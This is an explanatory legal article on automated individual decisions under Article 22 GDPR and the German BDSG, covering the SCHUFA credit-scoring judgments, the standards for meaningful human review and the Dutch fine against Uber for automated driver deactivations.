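# Automated individual decisions under Article 22 GDPR and the German Federal Data Protection Act

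## The rule in Article 22 and the German statutes that go with it

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes on its own and that have serious consequences for the people concerned. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act (Bundesdatenschutzgesetz, BDSG) supplements the rule by allowing such decisions for insurance claims and for scoring.

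An online loan application is a typical case. A woman applies for €5,000 on a bank's website and enters her income, rent and employer. The bank's software sends her details to SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, which sells assessments of people's creditworthiness to banks, landlords and other businesses. SCHUFA returns a score, say a 91 per cent likelihood that she will repay. The bank's cut-off is 94 per cent, so a refusal appears on her screen a few seconds after she submits the form, without any employee having looked at the application.

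Most of the vocabulary for this case comes from Article 4 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). The woman is the data subject, the person whose data the bank and SCHUFA process. The bank is a controller, an organisation that determines why and how it processes personal data. SCHUFA is also a controller, because it decides itself which records to keep and how to calculate with them. A firm that only ran the bank's servers on instructions would be a processor. SCHUFA's calculation is profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. The result is a score, a probability value computed about a person. "Score" is a term from German law that the GDPR does not define.

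### The four paragraphs of Article 22

Article 22(1) gives the data subject a right not to be subject to certain decisions. The right applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision that meets these three conditions is an Article 22 decision. Although the paragraph is worded as a right, supervisory authorities and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of the GDPR binds national courts, treat it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects.

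The refused loan easily meets the conditions. Recital 71, one of the explanatory notes printed before the articles in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016), gives it as an example, along with online recruiting "without any human intervention". Guidance for businesses from the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes a legal effect as one on a person's rights or legal status, such as the right to vote. It describes a significant effect as one on a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, and gives a refused credit application as an example.

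The case can fall outside Article 22 if one fact changes. If a loan officer reviews the application and has the authority, information and time to overturn the result, the decision is no longer based solely on automated processing. Lawyers call this meaningful human involvement. If the bank uses the woman's profile only to choose which of two savings brochures to send her, the effect on her is too slight for the rule to apply. Article 22 therefore does not restrict profiling by itself, although other parts of the GDPR still apply to it.

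Paragraph 2 contains three exceptions. A controller may leave the decision to the machine if

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject (point a),
- EU law or the law of a member state authorises it and lays down suitable protective measures (point b), or
- the data subject has given explicit consent (point c).

The European Commission takes "necessary" in point (a) to mean that there is no other way to reach the same goal, and gives an online loan as an example. The example fits this definition poorly, because a bank can nearly always have an employee read the application.

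Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on the contract or consent exception has to provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. The woman could ask for an employee to take up her case, point out that SCHUFA's records still show a debt she has paid off, and demand a new decision. Paragraph 3 does not apply to decisions that a statute authorises under point (b). For those, the authorising statute itself has to contain the safeguards, so their quality depends on the legislature.

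Paragraph 4 narrows all three exceptions for decisions that use special-category data. Article 9 gives extra protection to data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and to genetic data, biometric data used for identification, health data and data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation. An Article 22 decision may use these data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards. A bank whose software considers an applicant's illness therefore cannot rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract.

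### How the GDPR and the BDSG fit together

The GDPR is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds people, companies and authorities directly in every member state, so the woman can rely on Article 22 against the bank without any German statute repeating it. The *Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG)* (2017) covers matters that the GDPR leaves to national parliaments, and under § 1(5) it does not apply where EU law applies directly.

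An opening clause is a GDPR provision that leaves a gap for national law to fill. For automated decisions, the relevant opening clause is Article 22(2)(b), which exempts decisions authorised by law. It lets the German parliament permit decisions that Article 22(1) would otherwise prohibit, provided that the law includes safeguards.

A German provision made under Article 22(2)(b) can only permit the bank to let software take the decision. The bank also needs a legal basis for processing the applicant's data, as Article 6 of the GDPR requires for any processing of personal data. That basis might be consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that outweighs the data subject's. The joint conference of Germany's federal and state data-protection authorities (Datenschutzkonferenz, DSK) insisted on this in November 2026 in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026).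 It called the list of legal bases in Article 6 exhaustive. In its view, national rules would breach EU law if they went beyond creating an exception and set their own conditions for the lawful processing of particular data. The DSK relied on the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, best known for holding that a credit agency's score can itself be an Article 22 decision.

### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

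Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the rule to the French data-protection law of 6 January 1978, which restricted court decisions based on automated assessments of human behaviour. The French law also covered public authorities and private parties. Its Article 2 barred judges from basing an assessment of someone's conduct on a computer-generated profile at all, but barred public authorities and private parties only from using such a profile as their sole ground for a decision. Later European law adopted this second, narrower restriction.

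Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, adopted on 24 October 1995, extended the idea to the whole Union. It replaced the French prohibitions with a right for every person and added the requirement that the decision produce legal effects or significantly affect the person. The right applied only where the processing was meant to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct. The exceptions were generous, since a decision about a contract could be automated if it granted the person's request or if there were suitable measures such as a chance for the person to give their point of view. A directive, unlike a regulation, obliges member states to pass their own laws, so people in Germany benefited from Article 15 only through a German statute.

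Germany implemented the directive in the old *Bundesdatenschutzgesetz (BDSG)* (2010), where § 6a had dealt with automated decisions since 2001. The German version turned the right into a prohibition addressed to whoever takes the decision. An amendment that took effect in 2010 clarified, as the directive had not, that a decision counts as solely automated if no natural person has assessed the substance of the case and decided on that basis. A bank therefore could not avoid the prohibition by having an employee merely pass on the computer's result. The same amendment introduced a separate provision on scoring, § 28b, whose content moved to § 31 when the new BDSG took effect in 2018.

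The GDPR, adopted on 27 April 2016 and applicable since 25 May 2018, displaced § 6a. Article 22 returned to the wording of a right and changed the substance in several places:

| | Article 15 of the 1995 directive | Article 22 GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Needed a national statute | Applies directly |
| Contracts | Allowed if the request was granted or suitable measures existed | Allowed only if the decision is necessary, and with safeguards |
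| Consent | No exception | Exception for explicit consent |
| Minimum safeguards | A chance to state one's view, as an example | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view, a way to contest |
| Special-category data | No separate limit | Paragraph 4 |

It is less clear than the table suggests that these changes add protection, because controllers can now rely on consent, an exception the directive did not offer. In the chapter *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2017), Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave concluded that Article 22 is stronger on its face than the directive's provision, but doubted that it would have much practical impact.

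Article 22 now covers automated processing "including profiling", and the word "including" suggests that it also covers decisions that do not evaluate anyone's personality, such as those made by a program that applies a fixed tariff. Recital 71, however, still describes the decision as one "evaluating personal aspects", much as the 1995 Data Protection Directive did. The broader reading is more convincing, because a recital helps to interpret the article but cannot override it.

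The GDPR no longer contains the old exception for decisions that grant a person's request. The German parliament kept it only for insurance, in a provision of the BDSG.

### The German provisions in force in December 2026

Three sections of the BDSG deal with automated individual decisions:

- § 37 allows insurers to decide automatically on claims under an insurance contract, if they grant the request or apply binding fee rules for medical treatment.
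- § 37a, in force since 20 November 2026, allows automated decisions based on scores under conditions on the data used, and replaces § 31.
- § 54 applies to the police and other law-enforcement bodies, which may take solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects or serious consequences only where a legal provision allows it.

The first two rest on the opening clause in Article 22(2)(b). activeMind.legal's *§ 37 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives the English wording of the insurance provision. The scoring provision entered the BDSG through a consumer credit bill. The Bundestag's legal affairs committee added it in April 2026 and deleted § 31 in the same step (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026).

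§ 54 is part of Germany's implementation of Directive (EU) 2016/680, which applies instead of the GDPR when the competent authorities process data to prevent or prosecute crime, so nobody can invoke it against a bank or an insurer. The section also flatly prohibits profiling that uses special-category data and results in discrimination, as the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) noted in *Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall und Profiling* (2019).

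Other German statutes besides the BDSG also use the opening clause. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages identified three further provisions that let public authorities issue binding decisions by computer alone. All three predate May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply. In general administrative procedure, a legal provision must permit the automated decision and the authority must have no discretion in the matter. Social-security and tax offices may automate a decision as long as nothing about the individual case calls for an official. A taxpayer can call for one by filling in the field of the tax return meant for remarks that need a human reader. Automated tax assessments affect far more people than refused loans do, and they show that solely automated decisions with legal effect can be routine.

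### Supervision and fines

The data-protection authorities of the 16 federal states supervise private companies. Normally the authority of the state where a company has its seat is responsible, so the commissioner of Hesse supervises SCHUFA, which is based in Wiesbaden. The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) supervises federal authorities and, among companies, only telecommunications and postal firms (Cornelißen 2026, *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln*). All these authorities sit in the DSK, which publishes common positions. Companies can learn from these what to expect from the regulators, but courts are free to disagree.

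A data subject can complain to an authority free of charge or sue the controller. Civil claims can go up to the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest court in civil matters, and any German court can refer a question about the meaning of Article 22 to the CJEU.

Breaches of Article 22 can lead to fines under the GDPR of up to €20 million or, for companies, 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit for large companies, and Rijo reports a fine of €825 million against the ride-hailing company Uber over automated decisions. German public authorities are exempt from fines under § 43(3) BDSG.

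The federal cabinet agreed on 2 December 2026 to move the supervision of companies "as completely as possible" from the states to the BfDI, through a reform of the BDSG announced for 2027. The state commissioners call the plan legally untenable, according to *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* (Dachwitz, 2026). The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, has put forward a rival bill that would keep the federal structure and make cooperation between the authorities binding (*Bundesrat will Bundesdatenschutzgesetz ändern*, Deutscher Bundestag, 2026).

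## When a score or recommendation counts as a decision

Article 22 covers only decisions, a term the GDPR does not define. In the loan case, the bank's refusal is plainly a decision, and SCHUFA's calculation of the score could be one too. If it is, SCHUFA needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2), and the woman can ask SCHUFA as well as the bank how the result came about.

A decision settles, or largely settles, how someone will treat a particular person. Profiling only evaluates or predicts. SCHUFA can calculate a score for a man who never applies for a loan, a flat or a phone contract, and the score then has no effect on him. A decision also need not involve profiling. For example, a university's portal may reject every application that arrives after the deadline. Recital 71 makes the distinction slightly less clear by referring to profiling "where it produces legal effects", which suggests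 that a profile could have effects without anybody acting on it.

Software prepares a decision when it collects documents, calculates the ratio of rent to income or prioritises a file, and leaves the outcome to somebody else. In practice, however, a preparatory step may already determine the outcome. If a bank refuses every applicant with a SCHUFA score below 94 per cent, for example, a score of 91 per cent leaves the bank nothing to decide.

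### The refused loan in case C-634/21

The leading authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually cited as case C-634/21 or the SCHUFA judgment. A lender refused the claimant, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA which data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its contractual partners, and that they made the actual decisions about contracts.

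OQ complained to the data-protection commissioner of Hesse on 18 October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint on 3 June 2020 because it had not been established that SCHUFA had failed to meet the requirements of § 31 BDSG, the scoring provision then in force. OQ challenged the decision in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which suspended the case on 1 October 2021 and referred questions to the CJEU.

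The Wiesbaden court doubted SCHUFA's account of who decides, because it had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. It therefore asked whether the automated calculation of a score is itself an Article 22 decision if the agency passes the score to another company that "draws strongly" on it in entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person.

SCHUFA argued that the CJEU should not answer the Wiesbaden court's question. In its view, that court could check only whether the commissioner had dealt with the complaint, not the result. SCHUFA also said that it had given OQ enough information and had already erased the score. The CJEU rejected both points. It held that courts may fully review a commissioner's decision on a complaint, and that the question was not hypothetical because the answer determined which standard the Wiesbaden court had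 to apply.

The Court of Justice of the European Union sided with OQ. It held that calculating the score is an Article 22 decision if the third party that receives the score draws strongly on it.

### How the CJEU read the word "decision"

Because Article 22(1) also covers effects that are not legal, the CJEU inferred that a decision need not be a legal act such as a refusal or a termination. Recital 71 supported this by saying that a decision "may include a measure". The court therefore found the concept of a decision "broad enough to encompass the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness". The Advocate General, an adviser who proposes an answer before the judges decide, had reached the same view in March 2023.

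The judges dealt briefly with the other two conditions. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring is profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described it as automated. The condition on effect was also met, because a score that leads to a refusal in almost all cases affects the applicant at least significantly.

The bank's heavy reliance on the score thus supports two of the three conditions. It shows that the score has a serious effect, and it makes the calculation a decision rather than preparation for one. The same score of 91 per cent, calculated by SCHUFA from the same records with the same formula, may or may not be a decision, depending on what the recipient does with it.

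The bank's refusal is still a decision even though the score is also one. The CJEU left open whether the refusal also meets the conditions of Article 22(1), so SCHUFA and the bank may each have taken an Article 22 decision about the same loan, each with separate duties. SCHUFA had to rely on an exception, and the CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to examine whether § 31 BDSG provided a valid one.

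### The argument from a gap in protection

The wording of Article 22 would have allowed the narrower answer as well, since "decision" in ordinary speech hardly includes a percentage. The judges supported the broad answer with an argument about what would happen otherwise:

1. Three parties are involved. The agency calculates, the bank decides about the contract, and the applicant bears the result.
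2. Suppose that only the bank's act can be a decision. The agency's calculation is then mere preparation, and the conditions in Article 22(2) to (4) do not apply to it, although it is automated and weighs heavily on the applicant.
3. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. If the agency takes no such decision, the applicant cannot demand this information from the agency.
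4. The bank may owe her the information, if its own refusal is an Article 22 decision. But it generally does not have it.
5. Companies could therefore escape Article 22 by dividing one decision between them, and the applicant would get an explanation from neither.
6. Article 22 exists to protect people against the particular risks of automated evaluation, among them errors and discrimination. The broad reading of "decision" serves this purpose and the narrow one defeats it.

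The fourth step is the weakest because it only describes business practice. A bank could require SCHUFA by contract to explain every score it buys, and a legislature could require agencies to supply an explanation. The judges considered neither possibility. Still, the step described OQ's position accurately, since SCHUFA knew the formula but had referred her to companies that had only the score.

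SCHUFA's answer to OQ also contains the main objection to the ruling, that it makes an agency answer for conduct it does not control. SCHUFA does not set the bank's cut-off, may not know what else the bank considers, and cannot stop a bank employee from following the score without question. It might send the same score to one bank that refuses the loan automatically and to another whose staff weigh it against twenty years of punctual payments. Calculating the score would be a decision in the first case, prohibited unless an exception applies, but not in the second, although SCHUFA did the same thing in both. The safeguards also suit an agency poorly, because a SCHUFA employee can check the records behind a score but cannot grant a loan.

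The objection has some force where fines or damages are at stake. It has less where the only question is whether SCHUFA must explain its own calculation, since no other company can explain it. SCHUFA also sells its scores to help businesses decide about contracts. It can ask its customers how they use the scores and restrict that use by contract. A corrected score does help the applicant if the bank relies on the score, which is the only situation the ruling covers.

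The reply does not solve the problem of finding out what the bank did. An agency that is liable only when a bank relies strongly on its score will ask for evidence of that reliance, and that evidence is in the bank's files.

### What "draws strongly" requires

The CJEU set no threshold. In its answer it refers to a third party that "draws strongly" on the score, and in its reasoning to a score that "plays a determining role". The only measure it had was the finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The German text of the judgment is the authentic one because German was the language of the case. It requires the contract to depend *maßgeblich* on the score, which means decisively or to a substantial degree and sounds somewhat stricter than "draws strongly".

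A practical way to apply the test is to ask whether a better score would have changed the outcome. If the woman would have got the loan with a score of 95 per cent, her score was decisive, even though the bank also looked at her income. If the bank would have refused her even at 99 per cent because her income was too low, her score was not decisive.

Applicants can rarely answer that question themselves, because banks often give no reasons for a refusal and keep their lending rules confidential. After December 2023, the dispute in the German courts therefore shifted from what counts as a decision to who must prove that one was made.

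### German courts disagree about proof

In April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth eased the burden on claimants by presuming that the score had been decisive. Appeal courts were stricter. In a notice of 14 July 2025, the Munich appeal court refused an injunction against automated scoring to a claimant who had not set out a decision based decisively on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring ohne Darlegung einer maßgeblich auf dem Score beruhenden Entscheidung*, 2025). It also objected to requests for a declaration that scoring is generally unlawful, which are inadmissible if they leave unclear whether the claimant means particular past scores or every future score.

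The Munich text is a preliminary notice that the appeal court intends to dismiss the appeal without a hearing, so it carries less weight than a judgment. But the Bamberg appeal court, which hears appeals from Bayreuth, also took a restrictive approach in January 2026, while the Dresden appeal court ordered SCHUFA to disclose more about its calculations. Whether someone with a bad score and a refused contract wins could therefore depend on where in Germany the case is heard.

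Both views find support in the SCHUFA judgment. The Munich court took the judgment's condition seriously, because the CJEU did not declare every score a decision and relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings about banks. The Bayreuth court was closer to the judgment's purpose, because the legal gap that the CJEU closed reopens at the evidence stage if applicants must first prove what happened inside the bank. The Munich view is the better reading of the condition's wording, but it leaves most applicants unable to meet the condition.

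### The BGH judgments of 21 October 2026

The dispute reached the BGH through the courts in Dresden. According to the news agency dpa-AFX in *Bundesgerichtshof prüft Auskunftsanspruch gegen Schufa* (2026), the court was due to hear five parallel cases on 18 June 2026. It decided four of them on 21 October and summarised the judgments in its press release 198/2026.

*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a letter dated 4 October 2023 that one of the claimants received from SCHUFA. It contained a table of every score that SCHUFA had sent to its customers about him in the previous twelve months. Each score was listed with a rating grade, the probability that he would meet his obligations, and a risk assessment for groups of data such as earlier payment problems, credit activity and the length of his credit history. The letter also included a general "base score" of 20.22 per cent.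 For enquiries from the same bank, the probabilities ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and nothing in the letter explained why they differed.

He sued for an explanation of how SCHUFA had calculated his scores. The Chemnitz regional court dismissed that part of his claim. On appeal, the Dresden court ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it had weighted the data. Schebitz (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that he and the other claimants also wanted SCHUFA to reimburse what they had spent on lawyers before going to court.

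The BGH set aside the four Dresden judgments, though only in part according to Schebitz, and sent the cases back. SCHUFA does not have to explain every score in detail. According to Nicolas's summary of the ruling in *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), it must do so only if the score was decisive for a decision with considerable consequences, such as a company's refusal to enter into a contract, and the person asking for the explanation must in principle set out and prove that connection.

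The BGH then made the proof much easier. A claimant initially needs to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision about a contract soon afterwards. From these two facts the court presumes that the score was decisive. The sending of the score is often easy to prove, because a letter like the one from October 2023 lists the scores SCHUFA has sent out. A dated refusal should be enough to prove the company's decision.

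Lawyers call this a factual presumption, an inference from what usually happens. It suits the facts of C-634/21 well, since a low score nearly always led to a refusal there. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) compares it to assuming that a flash of lightning caused the thunder that followed. She also writes that the burden of proof is reversed, which probably goes too far, because a factual presumption normally leaves the burden where it was. SCHUFA only has to raise serious doubt that the score led to the refusal, for instance with a statement from the bank that the applicant had no regular income. The claimant then has to prove the connection.

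Even so, the presumption leaves SCHUFA to find out why the bank refused, which it can do because it has a contract with the bank. The applicant has no comparable way to find out. The presumption also partly answers the objection about control, because an agency that had no influence on the outcome can now show it.

The shorter the interval between a score and a refusal, the stronger the inference that the score led to the refusal. A refusal that appears on the screen a few seconds after the bank's enquiry is a very clear case. The inference is weaker if a landlord receives a score in March and lets the flat to somebody else in May, because other factors may have influenced the choice in the meantime.

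#### Who won?

Each side gained something from the judgments. SCHUFA welcomed the result in a press release, and Hesse (2026) points out in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that it does not have to supply anything further for the time being. Nicolas wrote in his headline that the BGH had ruled in favour of the data collectors, while Pfitzer emphasised how much easier it had become to prove a case. The German courts had been split, and the BGH adopted part of each position. It requires an actual decision, as the Munich court did, and spares claimants the inquiry into the bank's internal affairs, as the Bayreuth court had done.

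The Dresden court must now examine whether the four claimants meet the condition. If they do, the letters of 2023 were not enough, and the court must also determine how much more SCHUFA has to tell them. The claimants may reword requests that the BGH found too vague. The lawyers' fees remain undecided.

Hubrig accepts the presumption as progress but objects to the condition. She thinks the BGH has turned the right of access from a way to control one's own data into a way to limit damage afterwards. Someone who wants to know how SCHUFA's formula works before applying for a mortgage has to wait until a bank has refused one. Article 15(1)(h) GDPR gives her some support, because it requires information about the logic involved "at least" for Article 22 decisions, which suggests that a controller may owe it in other cases too.

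The BGH's condition nevertheless follows fairly directly from the SCHUFA judgment. If a score becomes a decision only through a third party's use of it, an unused score is not yet a decision. People can still ask SCHUFA at any time which data it holds about them and have errors corrected, since that part of the right of access does not depend on Article 22. On the BGH's reading, however, they cannot find out before a refusal how each entry counts towards the score.

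The four cases concern SCHUFA's old scores, and in 2026 the company introduced a new one with twelve published criteria. The rule on proof will still apply, because it concerns the link between a score and a contract, not how the agency calculates the score. The judgments deal only with access to information, but claims for an injunction or damages under Article 22 depend on the same link. It would be odd if courts presumed that link only in access claims.

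### A fraud flag, a tenant score and a ranked list of applicants

The CJEU and the BGH dealt with credit scores. Whether other kinds of output count as decisions has to be determined from the reasoning in C-634/21 and the examples in recital 71.

Suppose an online shop sends every order to a fraud-detection service, which flags the suspicious ones. If an employee phones those customers and ships half of the flagged orders, the flag only helps prepare the employee's decision. If the shop's software cancels every flagged order, the shop has made an automated decision. Under the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment, the service has made one too, because the shop draws strongly on its flag.

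The case against the service is in one respect stronger than the case against SCHUFA. A bank that receives a score of 91 per cent still has to choose its own cut-off, whereas the service has already decided how suspicious an order must look to be flagged. There is usually a probability behind the flag, which weakens any argument that a plain yes or no is not the "probability value" the CJEU spoke of. It would also be odd if an agency could avoid Article 22 by rounding its results. Recital 71 lists the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions, which would make little sense if fraud detection could never amount to such a decision.

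A temporary block is harder to classify. For example, a bank's software might freeze an account because of an unusual transfer, four days before an employee reviews the case. The employee decides whether the freeze continues, but the software alone imposed it, so it seems right to treat the freeze as a separate decision. Whether it affects the customer seriously enough for Article 22 is another question, which will depend on circumstances such as whether rent was due that week.

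Tenant scores fit the pattern of the SCHUFA judgment more closely, because a lease is a contract and the landlord is a third party. A housing company whose system rejects everyone below a certain score draws strongly on that score. A private landlord who meets eight applicants and glances at their scores may not. Applying the judgment is difficult because a good score is often necessary to get a flat but hardly ever sufficient. If forty people apply for one flat, thirty-nine will be rejected, perhaps most of them with excellent scores. The score was decisive for an applicant who fell below the company's limit, but not for one who met it and was rejected for another reason, such as having a dog.

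Under the BGH's rule, both applicants can initially rely on the presumption because the landlord turned them down soon after receiving their scores. In the second case, SCHUFA could easily shake the presumption by pointing to the thirty-eight others. In the first, it would need the housing company's help, and the company's records would confirm that the score was what mattered.

The position is less clear when the applicant orders a certificate with her score and hands it to the landlord herself. The Wiesbaden court asked about scores that the agency transmits to the third party, and the CJEU answered only that the score "is transmitted", without saying by whom. The gap argument applies equally here, because the landlord knows no more about the formula than a bank does. The BGH's presumption would be harder to use, though, because SCHUFA's list of recipients would not show the landlord, and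 the applicant would have to prove by other means that he had seen the score.

A single ranking of job applicants can be preparation for some of them and a decision for others. An employer's software might rank 300 applications by how well they match the advertised post, after which a recruiter reads the first twenty and invites six. For those twenty applicants, the ranking only determined the order in which the recruiter read their applications. The other 280 were rejected without a human considering their applications, which comes very close to the recruiting example in recital 71.

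Under C-634/21, whether a score or ranking counts as a decision depends on how the recipient uses it in practice. The banks in that case were free to lend to people with low scores but almost never did. An employer's objection that the software rejected nobody and that the recruiter was free to scroll down is therefore not enough. An employer that records which applications its recruiters open can easily check how they use the ranking. If hardly anyone below place twenty ever gets an interview, the ranking counts as the decision for the remaining 280 applicants. The same applies to a program that marks each application "invite" or "decline" and describes the mark as a recommendation.

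Whether a second company is responsible for the ranking depends on its role. A software supplier that runs the program on the employer's instructions is only a processor, so the decision is the employer's alone. A job platform that evaluates candidates on its own account and sells the results to employers is in much the same position as SCHUFA.

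## When a decision is based solely on automated processing

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Courts and regulators treat a decision as solely automated if no person had a real influence on the outcome, even if somebody took part in the procedure. Otherwise, a bank could avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal its software produces.

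If the loan officer's involvement is meaningful, the bank does not need an exception under paragraph 2 or have to provide the safeguards in paragraph 3. The involvement also has to come early enough. In its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, placed the reviewer between the computer's result and its consequences, while the reviewer can still prevent or change them. If a review starts only when a customer complains, it is a safeguard, and the decision remains solely automated.

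### The regulators' test

The usual test for human review comes from the WP251 guidelines, which the Article 29 Working Party adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. The Working Party, since replaced by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), was the joint body of Europe's data-protection authorities before the GDPR applied. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the main requirement as a review that is more than symbolic, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. An employee who weighs other factors before deciding on an automated recommendation meets the test, but one who routinely applies the software's results without influencing them does not.

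The reviewer's authority is the easiest element to check. If a loan officer can confirm a refusal on their own but needs a manager's signature to reverse it, most refusals will stand even if the officer disagrees with them.

The reviewer also needs information that the software did not use. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes this as a requirement of the guidance that the Dutch authority published in July 2025. An earlier draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), gives the example of a family in financial difficulty. A civil servant might once have talked to the family at home, but now both sides depend on an online form. Because some situations are too complicated for a form, the draft recommends giving the official room to depart from it.

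In its 2024 advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also expected the official to know how the automated process works and how it affects the final decision. A bank that buys scores from SCHUFA would find this hard, because SCHUFA does not tell it how each entry counts. For that bank, independent information seems more important than knowing the formula. A loan officer who has read two years of account statements can disagree with a score of 91 per cent without knowing how SCHUFA calculated it.

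The Dutch authority's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) adds time to the elements listed in WP251, warning that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. An employee who has to get through 240 refusals in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, hardly enough to open the account statements.

The guidelines set no minimum for how often a reviewer must depart from the software's result. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, lists override frequency and error detection rate as performance indicators for oversight in a May 2026 checklist (EDPS, 2026). The two figures are more useful together, because override frequency alone does not show how many mistakes the reviewers missed. Suppose a bank's reviewers correctly reverse 30 of 10,000 results, an override frequency of 0.3 per cent. They detected about 86 per cent of the software's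 mistakes if a later audit finds 35 in total, but only 5 per cent if it finds 600.

### The fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The case began in France in 2020, when the human-rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French data-protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of drivers. There were 171 drivers, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

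The authority found that Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts on its own between 2018 and 2022. Suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation. Low customer ratings could do the same, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the system's grounds for suspicion included unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that drivers accepted without intending to complete them. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked. CNIL, the French authority, attributes the finding in *Automated decisions* (2026) to the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

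The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts the fine at about 46 per cent of the legal maximum, which was roughly €1.78 billion based on Uber's 2025 turnover. The authority's published summary does not divide the fine between the two breaches, so it is unclear what the fine for the automated decisions alone would have been.

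Sterling reports that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief and that its policies provide for human review. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, including 126 in Europe deactivated for low ratings in 2021. By October 2026, Uber had stopped the practice and appealed, but no court had given a final ruling.

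Even if the courts accept Uber's explanation of the permanent deactivations, the temporary ones are still at issue. The authority treated these as automated decisions in their own right, which supports treating the frozen bank account the same way. Drivers lose fares while their accounts are deactivated, even if a human later reviews and reopens them.

### Evidence of human review in the Amsterdam judgments

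Because the authority found no human involvement at all, its decision gives little guidance on how much is enough. The Amsterdam court of appeal had dealt with that question on 4 April 2023, in three cases that a group of London drivers had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola. The drivers wanted information about the companies' algorithms. According to Metikoš, the court limited the right to that information to Article 22 decisions, so the drivers' claims depended partly on whether people had been involved in the decisions.

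One of the cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* sets out the two-step procedure Uber described. A program called ERAF first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the decision, and internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's findings. Both had to agree before an account was closed, according to the law firm De Clercq's account of the first-instance ruling. Based on Uber's description, the lower court found meaningful human intervention and dismissed the claim.

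The appeal court wanted evidence that the review had taken place as described. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case, Uber said that staff in Kraków investigated every fraud signal manually. But the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. Uber also had not explained how its employees influenced the results for three of the four drivers, or shown that anyone had contacted those three. The court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court, 2023) and that the three decisions were solely automated.

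The fourth driver lost on this point because he did not dispute that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The court considered the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible. Uber still closed the account, so the court evidently did not require the intervention to change the outcome. It accepted that somebody had given the driver a chance to influence the decision.

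An interview is good evidence of proper review because the driver can supply facts that the software lacks, such as a road closure that caused the detour. It is not conclusive, though, because an interviewer who has to follow the software whatever the driver says adds nothing. An employee who carefully compares the route with traffic reports may also review the case properly without speaking to anyone. A company that relies on a review without an interview needs records of it, such as the files the employee opened, the time spent, the reasons given and the results reversed. The EDPS checklist includes audit trails and decision logs for similar reasons.

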